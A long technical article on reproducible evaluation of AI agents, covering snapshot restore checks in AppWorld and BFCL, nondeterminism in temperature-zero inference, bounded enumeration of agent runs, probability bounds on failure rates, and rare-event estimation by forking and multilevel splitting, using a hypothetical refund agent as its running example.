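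#### Same checks passed, different behaviour afterwards

Liu and Lu then examined a long run that had passed every check under both settings. It included 65 interactions, 20 logins and 1,365 requests to the apps. The rows in the two restored databases also matched, but the two random-number generators were in different positions.

Liu and Lu sent the same request to each copy, asking the music service to send a password-reset code to a given email address. Both copies returned the same success message, but their stored data for the music account, the mailbox and the reset details now differed. When they set both generators to the same value just before the request, the differences disappeared. Both results held in two repetitions.

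The experiment shows that re-execution can fail when a copy draws a different reset code, because a later recorded step may type in the original one. It does not show that an agent would do worse in one copy than in the other, since either code could have been valid.

The second test used the same run and examined login tokens, the strings an app issues to show that a user has logged in. AppWorld chooses each token's expiry time at random. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction made all 20 logins produce the same token, as in the archived run. With the declared settings, the logins produced 20 different tokens. The run printed only the first token, so the output check did not reveal the difference.

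Liu and Lu ran a short program on both copies that logged out with the latest token and then tried to use the first one. In the copy with 20 tokens, the first was still valid, and the program could read from the music service and add a row to its playlists. In the copy with a single token, logging out had cancelled it, and both requests failed. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so no one could have predicted the result by comparing the databases.

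To confirm the cause, they made both copies log out with the first token, and both refused the requests. When both logged out with a different token, both accepted the requests. A technical failure prevented one of the two planned repetitions of this last test from finishing.

Grading in AppWorld also redirected parts of the export function to another set of databases, though it left the agent's data intact. If Liu and Lu had exported the databases after grading instead of before, strict matches would have fallen from 42 to 35 under the declared settings and from 68 to 58 with the generator reset. In all ten cases affected with the generator reset, exporting from references saved before grading restored the match.

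#### How far the results reach

The audit covers only failed runs, from one agent program and one model on one old version of AppWorld. Both follow-up tests used a single run, which Liu and Lu picked because it could explain the mechanism, so they don't show how often a copy that passes the checks later misbehaves. The results also don't show how a live agent would react to the differences.

The original program also may not have reset before each interaction, since Liu and Lu could not fully reconstruct how it handled randomness. Evaluators should not adopt this reset as a general remedy, because it gave all 20 logins the same token and would create a mismatch in an environment whose original run used 20 different ones.

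One case remained unknown even with a ten-minute limit, and the best attempts at it completed 91 of 99 interactions. Liu and Lu also re-executed 12 BFCL runs and found no discrepancies. This doesn't establish a general rate of agreement either, because they chose the runs to cover different tools and most of the calls went to the file system.

### Why a model varies at temperature zero

When a live agent continues from the restored state, the model adds its own variation. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how randomly it picks among them. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, but on most servers identical requests can still produce different text.

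Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the first step rounds away the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result every time. The order therefore varies mostly for reasons other than the one many engineers assumed, which was that processors working in parallel finish at unpredictable times.

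The main cause is that a server processes each request in a batch with other people's requests, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the batch size, so the server may add the same numbers in a different order at noon than at midnight. The resulting numerical differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model outputs, and all later text follows from that token.

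Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, so that the order of additions for each request stays the same whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new kernels took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the standard ones.

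#### What deterministic inference offers in 2026

Two popular programs for serving open models, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes based on this idea. But besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request with the same beginning. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the modes give exactly the same numbers under such changes. With Llama 3.1-8B, both of vLLM's configurations and one of SGLang's matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3-4B, all four configurations produced mismatches in every type of test.

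In the original run, the model generates the agent's plan one token at a time. After a restore, the server receives the same plan as part of the prompt and processes it in bulk. Qin and colleagues compared these two methods in one of these tests, and SGLang's other configuration matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons, even with Llama. A mismatch in the numbers does not always change the chosen token, but it can, so the deterministic mode alone cannot guarantee an identical continuation.

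Qin and colleagues built a server, Vosti, that fixes the choice of kernels in advance. They proved by computer that its output does not depend on scheduling or stored calculations. Its output matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic modes but more slowly than the standard modes.

Few commercial services work this way, partly because it is slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing determinism can force a whole batch through slower kernels and cut its throughput by 56 per cent. It proposes generating text quickly, checking it, and going back where the result differs from the reproducible one. *CoRun* (2026) instead proposes padding batches to a fixed shape so that the server can keep most of its ordinary kernels.

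An evaluator who uses a hosted model can install none of these. OpenAI offers a seed setting on a "best effort" basis and does not guarantee determinism. Some models no longer accept temperature zero. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, that model, launched in June 2026, requires the temperature to be 1.0 or unset. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the temperature setting, but the intermediary service OpenRouter accepts the request without a warning, so an evaluator may report a temperature that had no effect. Where a service accepts zero, consistency varies by model. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), which repeated each prompt ten times, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5 per cent.

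Temperature zero can also change what the evaluator is testing. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times per task at two temperatures. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of the tasks at temperature 1.0 but 20.4 per cent at zero, where its scores still varied between runs, from 18.2 to 21.4 per cent. If customers will use an agent at its normal temperature, the evaluator should usually test it at that temperature and repeat the runs.

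### Telling the agent's variation from the environment's

When two runs from the same snapshot end differently, the agent or the environment may be responsible. The evaluator can find out which by holding one fixed at a time. To test the environment, the evaluator executes the same recorded actions in several restored copies without the model, as Liu and Lu did, so any difference comes from the environment or the restore. To test the agent, the evaluator gives it tools that always return the same response to the same request, so any difference comes from the model or the program around it.

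Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, carried out the second kind of test with ten simulated tools for jobs such as searching email and scheduling meetings. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, at temperature 1.0, which gave 1,140 runs. Yagubyan compared the runs of each task in pairs, using two measures:

- Tool-sequence similarity is 1 − d/m, where d is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, and m is the length of the longer list.
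- Argument consistency compares the inputs to the tools step by step. It divides the number of inputs that both calls share by the number that appear in either.

Both measures equal 1 when the runs agree completely. Average tool-sequence similarity was 0.87, but argument consistency was 0.69. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but gave them somewhat different inputs. When two runs diverged, 60 per cent of the time they did so within the first two steps. Since the tools were deterministic, none of this variation came from the environment.

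How consistent the agents' tool inputs were did not predict whether they completed the tasks correctly, but the consistency of their tool choices did. In the half of the results with the more consistent tool sequences, 90.2 per cent of runs were correct, against 61.2 per cent in the other half. An evaluator therefore gains little by requiring every input to be identical. In the refund test, a rephrased note to the customer may not matter, but a different order number would.

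Agents can also reach the same decision through different sequences of tool calls. *Replayable Financial Agents* describes a data-repair test in which one model reached the same decision in all three trials on 84 per cent of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26 per cent. In one case, the agent decided to quarantine a faulty record in all three trials, but in only one did it also call the tool that refers a problem to a person.

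How often all trials agree depends on the number of trials. Suppose an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently on each trial. All k trials then agree with probability 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73 per cent for three trials and 43 per cent for eight. Evaluators should therefore compare agents on equal numbers of trials.

In an ordinary run, the agent's choices can affect how much the environment varies. An agent that looks up a different order, for example, may reach a part of the shop where the tools fail more often. An evaluator therefore cannot find the environment's share of the variation on a live service by subtracting Yagubyan's figures from the total. The evaluator needs to test the restored environment with recorded actions before adding the agent.

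### A procedure for checking a restore

The refund agent's snapshot dates from just after the agent received the order record. The evaluator can check this snapshot in five steps before starting fifty continuations from it.

1. Write down what the check will compare, and when. For the refund agent, this is everything that the snapshot was meant to cover, plus the position of the random-number generator. The comparison takes place before the agent's next action. Some differences are harmless, such as the order of fields in a tool's response, but the evaluator should list these in advance. Otherwise it is tempting to excuse a mismatch after seeing it.

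2. Restore the snapshot twice, in separate fresh processes, and compare the copies with each other as well as with the original. If the copies disagree, something in the environment still varies, such as a clock or the order in which processes finish. If they agree with each other but not with the original, the snapshot probably left something out or the restore changed it. Liu and Lu's four database mismatches followed this second pattern.

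3. Run the same follow-up action on both copies, and on the original if it is still running, then compare the responses and the resulting data. The action should resemble what the agent might do next. Here the evaluator could issue the refund, look up recent orders and log in again. Liu and Lu demonstrated the value of this step with a deliberately incomplete copy of a BFCL file system. It passed the benchmark's own state check, but when they created a new file, the file appeared in the wrong folder. If the copies behave differently, the evaluator can set one suspect, such as the random seed, to the same value in both and repeat the action. A successful follow-up supports only continuations that rely on similar actions, so an evaluator who checked refunds has not checked password resets.

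4. Record unknowns separately from mismatches. A restore that runs out of time has not shown that the states differ, and dropping it hides a case that may be unusually long or complex. Under the declared settings, 66 of the 71 AppWorld cases matched on database and verdict, four differed and one was unknown. The true share of matches therefore lies between 66/71 and 67/71, or about 93 to 94 per cent. A partial result can still settle the question. If the printed output already differs, the case fails a check that requires matching output, even if nobody knows what its final database would have held.

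5. Save the final state before grading, and let the grader work on a separate copy. The evaluator should then grade the same run twice and confirm that neither the verdict nor the saved state changes. The grader also needs runs with known answers. For the shop, one should contain the forbidden refund and must fail, and another should contain a polite refusal with no refund and must pass.

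## Enumerating an agent's possible runs up to a bound

Once a restored snapshot has passed its checks, an evaluator can use it to follow every branch of a run instead of a random sample. For example, when the refund agent calls the refund tool, the tool may pay, refuse or time out. The evaluator restores the same snapshot three times, supplies a different response each time, and lets the agent continue to the next point where the response could vary. If the search reaches the end of every branch and no run contains a forbidden refund, the agent never issues one within the bounds of the search.

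### Searching with and without saved states

An explicit-state model checker visits every state that a system can reach, one at a time. The standard search, as Godefroid describes it, keeps one collection of states it still has to explore and another of states it has already visited:

1. Put the starting state in the first collection.
2. Take a state out. If the search has visited it before, discard it.
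3. Otherwise, record it as visited and list every step that the system could take from it.
4. Carry out each of those steps from that same state, restoring it in between, and add the resulting states to the first collection.
5. Repeat until the first collection is empty.

The record of visited states saves a lot of work, because many sequences of steps lead to the same state. VeriSoft, Godefroid's checker for C programs, stores no states. It therefore has to restart the program and re-execute the earlier steps to return to a branching point, and it can't detect when it reaches a state it has already visited.

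Such a search also cannot detect when a program is repeating the same states, so VeriSoft limits its depth. Godefroid proves that the search, although it skips redundant reorderings, finds every deadlock and broken assertion if the set of reachable states is finite and contains no cycles. With a depth limit, the guarantee applies only up to that depth. In practice, he cared more about finding errors than about proving their absence. In one 2,500-line program, two robots would occasionally stop moving for no apparent reason, and nobody could reliably reproduce the fault. Within a few minutes, VeriSoft found a 29-step sequence that led to it.

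*Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues) describes CHESS, a Microsoft tool that does the same for multithreaded programs. CHESS runs a test from the start, repeats its earlier scheduling choices up to a chosen point, and then makes a different choice. One library's test had failed once after months of passing. CHESS found the cause, a deadlock, in just over twenty seconds, after trying 6,737 thread orderings.

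If something outside the tool's control varies and the program stops following the recorded choices, CHESS retries. If the retry also fails, it abandons part of the search at that point. Musuvathi and colleagues accept this loss of coverage because they want to find bugs. An evaluator who wants to claim that a failure never happens has to count every abandoned branch as unexplored.

With an agent, the evaluator can re-execute the recorded actions up to the branching point without calling the model. This avoids paying for the same model output again and prevents the model from choosing a different action before that point. The agent's context then comes from the record, so the environment's responses during re-execution have to match the recorded ones.

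### Sampling schedules from seeds

Database engineers use a related method, deterministic simulation testing, which does not try every branch. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes running a whole simulated cluster of this distributed database, including its disks and network, in a single thread. The simulation makes machines crash, connections fail and disks fill up. A developer quoted by Willison (2024) explains that the same random seed always produces the same events in the same order. The team could therefore repeat even the rarest failure as often as it liked, with extra logging. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) describes a newer database built on the same principle.

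The FoundationDB team runs tens of thousands of simulations every night and estimates that the total is equivalent to about a trillion hours of processor time, but each seed selects only one schedule of events. Suppose a test has 729 equally likely schedules and only one triggers a failure. Running 729 random seeds would miss it about 37 per cent of the time, and covering every schedule would take about 5,200 seeds on average. A systematic search would cover them all in exactly 729 runs, and the tester would know when it was complete.

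Some evaluators use seeds in this way for agents. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark that injects seven kinds of fault into an agent's tools, including timeouts, malformed output and contradictory evidence. The seeds let evaluators test competing systems on matched faults, which makes the comparison fairer but does not make the test exhaustive.

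### How fast the branches multiply

Runs can branch because of the environment or the agent's policy. If the model uses greedy decoding (temperature zero) and the server's inference is repeatable, the agent does the same thing whenever it sees the same context, so only the environment causes branching. If the environment has three possible responses at each of six points, there are 3⁶ = 729 runs. At 30 seconds each, one machine finishes them in about six hours.

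If the agent samples its actions, the number of possible runs grows with its choices too. Five possible actions at each of ten steps give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 runs, even when the environment never varies. At the same speed, one machine would need more than nine years to run them all. If the environment also had three possible responses at six of the ten steps, there would be more than seven billion runs.

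Snapshots reduce this work, since the evaluator doesn't have to repeat the shared beginning of each run:

| Source of branching | Runs | Steps when every run restarts | Steps with snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three responses at six points | 729 | 4,374 | 1,092 |
| Five actions over ten steps | 9,765,625 | 97,656,250 | 12,207,030 |

The work falls by at most a factor equal to the number of steps in a run. For a ten-step search, that is at most a factor of ten, but adding an eleventh step makes the search five times larger.

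Narrowing the claim helps much more. Musuvathi and colleagues faced the same exponential growth in the number of thread orderings as the number of steps increased. They limited how often the scheduler could interrupt a thread. With at most c interruptions in a program of k steps, the number of orderings grows roughly as kᶜ, and two interruptions were enough to reproduce very serious bugs.

An evaluator can limit tool faults in the same way. Suppose one of the three responses at each point is normal and the other two are faults. There is one run without faults, 12 with one fault and 60 with two, so allowing at most two faults reduces the 729 runs to 73. The evaluator can then claim only that the agent never issues a forbidden refund when at most two responses are faulty. The evidence from CHESS concerns threads in ordinary programs, and agents may behave differently. For example, an agent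 might tolerate two timeouts but issue the refund by another route after the third.

Greedy decoding makes enumeration feasible, but it changes the policy. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) examined a small model that plans manufacturing steps and had scored 100 per cent on its test set. They measured how much probability the model gave to rule-breaking sequences that greedy decoding never produced but sampling could. If the shop will run its agent with sampling, 729 greedy runs without a forbidden refund do not show that customers will never receive one.

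### Why identical states rarely merge

Storing visited states shrinks a search only when different paths reach the same state. In the shop, one run may look up the order and then the customer's account, while another does the reverse. Both leave the database the same, so a checker for ordinary software would merge the two paths and explore what follows only once. But the agent's context is also part of the state, and the model may respond differently because the two conversations list the lookups in a different order. A checker that merged them would explore what follows one conversation and wrongly count the other as checked.

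This also undermines the shortcut that made VeriSoft practical, skipping reorderings of independent steps. Under Godefroid's definition, two steps are independent if neither can enable or prevent the other and both orders lead to the same state. When the policy takes its whole history as input, two of the agent's own steps will almost never lead to the same state in both orders. Steps that the agent never sees, such as two background programs writing to separate tables, can still do so.

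Small differences in the context also keep paths from merging. If the shop's tools return the current time or a new reference number with every response, no two paths will match. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the time and making reference numbers depend only on the order. Paths can also merge after the agent's program discards old messages, if everything the model will read from then on is identical.

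Matching the environment alone is useful for other purposes. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites whose behaviour follows an explicit deterministic state machine. They align successful and failed runs of the same task wherever both reach the same website state, then compare what each agent did next to find where the runs diverged. A shared website state doesn't guarantee that the agents would have acted alike from there, because they had seen different pages on the way.

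### A checker for agents without memory

Merging works fully when the policy is memoryless, meaning that it chooses an action from the current state and ignores how it got there. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a checker for language models used in this way. The user supplies a formal description of the environment, with the probability of each outcome of each action, and an event to check, such as a taxi running out of fuel. The tool then works as follows:

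1. It writes the starting state into a prompt and asks the model for an action.
2. It looks up every state that this action could lead to, and the probability of each.
3. It repeats the process for each new state until no new ones appear. States that the model's choices never reach stay out of the search.
4. It passes the resulting map to Storm, a model checker that calculates the exact probability of the event.

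Fixed random seeds keep the model's answer to a given prompt the same. The researchers tested five open models with between about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and compared them with policies that they had trained for each task by reinforcement learning:

| Task | Event | Probability with language models | With trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi on a grid | Runs out of fuel | 1 for three models, 0 for two | 0 |
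| Crossing a frozen lake | Falls into the water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four models, 0 for Mistral | 0.18 |
| Trading a stock | Goes bankrupt | 0.15 for Llama 3.2, 0 for three models, one unfinished after five hours | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading because the property the researchers checked covers falling into the water but not reaching the goal. The agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Mistral could reach just four of the lake's 16 squares, and on this map, with no chance of falling in, that is possible only if it answers "up" every time. It then slides back and forth along the top row and never gets near the goal in the opposite corner.

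These models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the probabilities are weak evidence about current agents. The small number of prompts the method needs is a more lasting result. A walk on the lake can last indefinitely, but the model's answer depends only on its position, so the checker needs at most 17 prompts, one for each square and one for the state after a fall. Storm can then calculate the probability over runs of any length. One of the lake tests still took more than four hours, probably because the model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, reasons at length before each answer.

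If the prompt also included the model's earlier moves, each possible history would need its own prompt. With up to three outcomes per move, there could be up to 59,049 histories after ten moves, and without a limit on the number of moves the search would never end. The method would therefore suit the refund agent only if its program built every prompt from only the order, the list of refunds and the customer's latest message. Such an agent is easier to verify but may fail to act on a promise it made two messages earlier. Results for it do not apply to an agent that keeps the conversation in its prompt.

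### Bounding the failure rate from part of the tree

An incomplete search can still bound the failure rate if the evaluator knows how probable each explored run is. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(run) = π(a₁ | h₁) · q(o₁ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · q(o₂ | s₂, a₂) · …

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a in context h, and q(o | s, a) is the probability that the environment gives response o to that action in state s. Every run is either explored or unexplored, so the probability of failure F splits into two parts:

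P(F) = P(F and explored) + P(F and unexplored)

The agent's failure rate is the probability of the explored runs that fail plus the probability of the unexplored runs that fail. The search gives the first part exactly. The second is between zero, if none of the unexplored runs fail, and P(unexplored), if they all do. Suppose the explored runs carry 95 per cent of the total probability, and those that fail carry 0.2 per cent. The failure rate is then between 0.2 per cent and 0.2 + 5 = 5.2 per cent. If the probabilities are right, this range has no margin of error, unlike an estimate from random runs. If none of the explored runs had failed, the range would be 0 to 5 per cent. To conclude that the failure never happens, the evaluator has to reduce the unexplored probability to zero.

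It makes sense to explore the most probable runs first. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) do this for single model responses in *BEAVER*. Their program repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished text, gets the probability of every possible next token from the model, and adds the extended texts to its list. A grader checks each completed text. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can resolve all texts above a chosen probability with fewer calls to the model.

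They tested five open models on responses of at most 32 tokens. In a test for toxic language, with a limit of 2,500 model calls per prompt, the method put the average probability of a harmless response from Qwen3-4B between 68.4 and 90.8 per cent. Sampling complete responses under the same limit and adding up the probabilities of the distinct ones gave a range of 65.4 to 99.7 per cent. Searching by probability gave a narrower range, but still left a gap of 22 points. An agent may write thousands of tokens in a run, so for now the method is practical only for short decisions or for models that are nearly certain at every step.

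Unexplored probability also accumulates across steps. An evaluator who covers 95 per cent of the agent's choices at each of ten steps covers only about 60 per cent of the runs (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). Covering 95 per cent of the runs requires covering about 99.5 per cent of the choices at every step.

LLMCHECKER, a tool described in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), illustrates how quickly enumeration becomes difficult. At each position, it keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen share, and sends the rest to a single end state. In one experiment the share was 80 per cent, with a maximum of 15 tokens per position. After five tokens, the explored texts may carry only a third of the total probability (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), or less where the maximum applied, yet the state graph for Mistral-7B still had about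 260,000 states. The reported probabilities are exact for the reduced process but only lower bounds for the full model.

#### The probabilities an evaluator needs

The calculation requires the model's probability for every token in every explored action, under the settings the agent will use. Wadhwa and colleagues note that their method works for models with public weights and for developers checking their own models, but not for models behind a commercial interface. Their guarantees also hold only at temperature 1, because other settings change the probabilities.

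The evaluator also needs the environment's probabilities. The evaluator knows these for a stand-in payment service designed to fail one time in twenty, but not for the real service. Without these probabilities, the evaluator can fix the environment's responses in advance and calculate a separate range for each set of responses.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which makes the calculation even harder because the probability of a refund call is then the sum over every piece of reasoning that could lead to it. Wadhwa and colleagues avoid this sum by sampling pieces of reasoning and calculating a range for the answer that follows each one. The range is certain for each sample, but any conclusion about the model's reasoning in general is statistical.

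Reading a model's reasoning is not a safe substitute for the calculation. In tests of two reasoning models on code, some samples had secure code drafted in the reasoning, but the final answer still had more than a 10 per cent chance of being insecure in 22 per cent of those samples for one model and 49 per cent for the other.

### Grouping equivalent actions

The figure of five actions per step depends on the evaluator grouping many different texts into each action. The refund agent could word the note on a refund in thousands of ways. An evaluator might treat all of them as "issue the refund", add up their probabilities and explore only one example. Chung and colleagues group raw clicks and keystrokes into actions such as searching or opening an item. This shortened the average run of one Claude-based agent from 14.3 interface actions to 9.3 grouped ones, and that of UI-TARS, a small open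 model, from 35.0 to 14.0.

Grouping fails if two members of a group can lead to different results, which can happen when the environment treats them differently. For example, two refund calls may name the same order but different amounts, and only the larger may need a manager's approval. Chung and colleagues avoid this by building each website on the same state machine that defines the groups, but an evaluator who adds groups to an existing shop has to check how its tools handle each variant.

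The agent's own wording can also affect what it does next. If one refund note reads "goodwill gesture" and another reads "customer entitled to exception", the second may make a further refund more likely. Gross and colleagues found a similar effect in their LLMCHECKER models when they replaced "player" in the prompt "The player won because" with near-synonyms. A continuation that leaned towards men was much more likely with "athlete" or "champ" than with "contestant" or "jock".

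A cautious evaluator counts only the probability of the texts explored. Suppose the refund group has a probability of 30 per cent at some step and the chosen example has 6 per cent. The other 24 points remain unexplored, which widens the range for the failure rate. The evaluator can count the whole group only if all its members lead to the same state. The agent's program can ensure this by converting each call into a standard form, discarding the note, and passing only that form to the tool and the model's context. The deployed agent would then have to work in the same way.

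### What "no failure found" proves

Suppose the evaluator finishes all 729 greedy runs and the grader finds no forbidden refund. The result is a proof, but only under the conditions of the search:

- **The model.** It covers these weights with greedy decoding on a server whose output is repeatable. An update to the model requires a new search.
- **The prompt.** It covers this exact wording of the shop's instructions and of the customer's request. A customer who phrases the complaint differently starts a different tree.
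- **The environment.** It covers this order and these three responses at each point. Repeating the search for 200 orders would take 145,800 runs, or about seven weeks on one machine. It would still leave out a fourth response that nobody thought of, such as a tool that reports an error after paying.
- **The horizon.** It covers the six branching points and whatever limit the evaluator set on the agent's actions. If some runs reached the limit before the agent had finished, the refund might have come next, so the evaluator should report how many did.
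- **The grader.** It covers failures that the grader can recognise. If the grader checks only the refunds table, an agent that issues store credit for the same amount will pass.

The grader may be the hardest of these to get right, because someone has to turn a written rule into an exact test. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary English into a formal planning language, and only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. The review also found no method that is reliable, complete and scalable while preserving both the meaning of the rules and the agent's usefulness. Its evidence is thin, and it gives seven of its nine main conclusions the lowest certainty rating.

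Runs that crashed, timed out or departed from their recorded beginning remain unexplored, and even one rules out a "never" claim. If 726 of the 729 runs finished without a forbidden refund and three timed out, the evaluator can report those counts. If the environment's probabilities are known, the combined probability of the three unfinished runs is an upper limit on the failure rate.

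## Estimating how often an agent fails, including rare failures

An evaluator who cannot search every possible run can still estimate the failure rate from a random sample. The simplest method is to reset the environment, run the agent n times from the same starting state, and divide the number of failures by n. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) points out that such sampling avoids state explosion and does not require a memoryless system, so it also suits agents that keep the whole conversation in their prompt.

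Ordinary sampling often misses rare failures, which matter when many people use a system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would then occur about 2,500 times a day, yet a test of 3,000 runs would almost certainly miss it. By forking runs from snapshots, an evaluator can spend more effort on runs that are heading for a failure. But continuations from one snapshot share a history, so they don't count as independent runs.

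### Independent runs from one reset

If each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the number of failures in n runs follows the binomial distribution. The observed share of failures is then an unbiased estimate of p, meaning that it would average p over many repeats of the whole test. The estimate from a single test can still be far from p. If 3 of 3,000 runs contain a forbidden refund, the estimate is 0.1 per cent, and the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.29 per cent.

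When no run fails, the estimate is zero, and so is the usual formula for its standard error. The evaluator can instead ask how high the rate could be before a clean test became implausible. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a forbidden refund, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 clean runs, which would take one machine 104 days at 30 seconds each.

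The grader's errors also limit how low a failure rate an evaluator can measure. If an agent fails once in 100,000 runs but the grader wrongly flags one correct run in 1,000, the measured failure rate will be about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. The evaluator can reread the flagged runs and remove the false alarms. Failures that the grader misses are harder to find, because they are among the many runs that passed.

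### Why forked runs count for less

Suppose the evaluator saves 100 runs of the refund agent just after it has written its plan, and starts 30 continuations from each. This produces 3,000 complete runs, though the agent has to run the beginning only 100 times. But if the agent concludes in its plan that the complaint justifies an exception, nearly all 30 continuations will end in a refund, and if it plans to refuse, almost none will, so later continuations from the same plan mostly repeat the earlier results.

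Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They describe it with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if continuations from the same prefix are no more alike than those from different prefixes, and 1 if they always end the same way. With m continuations from each prefix, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

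design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 30 continuations and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 6.8, so the 3,000 forked runs provide about as much information as 441 independent ones. If none of them failed, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.7 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

A test without failures cannot be used to estimate the correlation, because the data look the same whether failures would have been scattered evenly across the plans or concentrated in a few. The evaluator can borrow a value from a similar test in which some runs failed, or assume the worst case, in which each prefix counts as only one trial. In that case, 100 prefixes without a failure give an upper limit of about 3 per cent on the failure rate. This limit is valid whatever the correlation, because the chance that at least one of 30 continuations fails is at least as high as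 the chance that any particular one does.

For a fixed budget, the best number of continuations per prefix is

m = √[(cost of a prefix ÷ cost of a continuation) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a prefix takes nine times as many resources to run as a continuation, and the correlation between outcomes from the same prefix is 0.2, the best number of continuations per prefix is six. Forking 30 times would waste most of the extra continuations. Continuations that share a prefix count for less than independent runs only in claims about whole runs. An evaluator estimating how often the agent fails from one particular snapshot can count every continuation from it in full.

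Runs can also depend on one another because they share equipment. Wang, Kassem and Barker (2026), in *When, Which, and What to Fork*, ran batches of up to 128 coding agents on the same task, and in some batches later agents started from snapshots of earlier ones. The agents in a batch shared one model server, so the researchers counted each batch, not each agent, as one independent observation. In one setting, three batches of 128 agents had a solve rate of 27.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 24.4 percentage points. If the 384 attempts had been independent, the margin would have been about 4 points. The reported margin is wider partly because three batches are too few to measure the variation between batches well.

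### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Splitting writes a very small probability as a product of larger ones. The method dates from the 1950s, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015). López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, use it to estimate how often a wireless network fails to recover from a disruption. Their procedure would work as follows for an agent:

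1. Choose stages that every failing run has to pass through. For a forbidden refund they might be that the customer disputes a refusal, the agent offers to look for an exception, its plan says that one applies, it calls the refund tool, and the tool pays.
2. Start M runs. Let each continue until it reaches the first stage or ends, and take a snapshot of every run that reaches the stage.
3. Write down the share of the M runs that got there.
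4. Draw M times at random from the snapshots, putting each one back after it is drawn, and start a new continuation from each draw.
5. Repeat for each later stage, then multiply the shares.

Suppose that there are five stages, that a run at one stage reaches the next with probability 0.1, and that M is 1,000. About 100 continuations will reach each new stage, and the estimate will be close to 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. López and Azarbahram give an approximate formula for the relative variance, which is the variance divided by the square of the true rate:

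relative variance ≈ Σ (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM)

Here pₖ is the probability of passing stage k. Each of the five stages contributes 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, for a total relative variance of 0.045. The relative error is the square root of that, about 21 per cent. With direct sampling, the relative variance is (1 − p)/(pN) for N runs, so the same accuracy takes about 2.2 million runs. At 30 seconds per run, one machine would need more than two years to complete them, compared with less than two days for the 5,000 continuations.

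The choice of stages matters a great deal. The table applies the same formulas to a rate of 1 in 100,000:

| Method | Runs or continuations | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 5,000 | 447% |
| Two stages of probability 0.0032 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Five stages of probability 0.1 | 5,000 | 21% |
| Four stages of 0.5 and one of 0.00016 | 5,000 | 250% |
| Direct sampling | 2.2 million | 21% |

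*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) explains that, for a given number of stages, variance is lowest when the probability of passing each stage is the same. With the uneven stages in the fourth row, the evaluator would report a failure rate of zero about 85 per cent of the time, because no continuation would pass the last stage.

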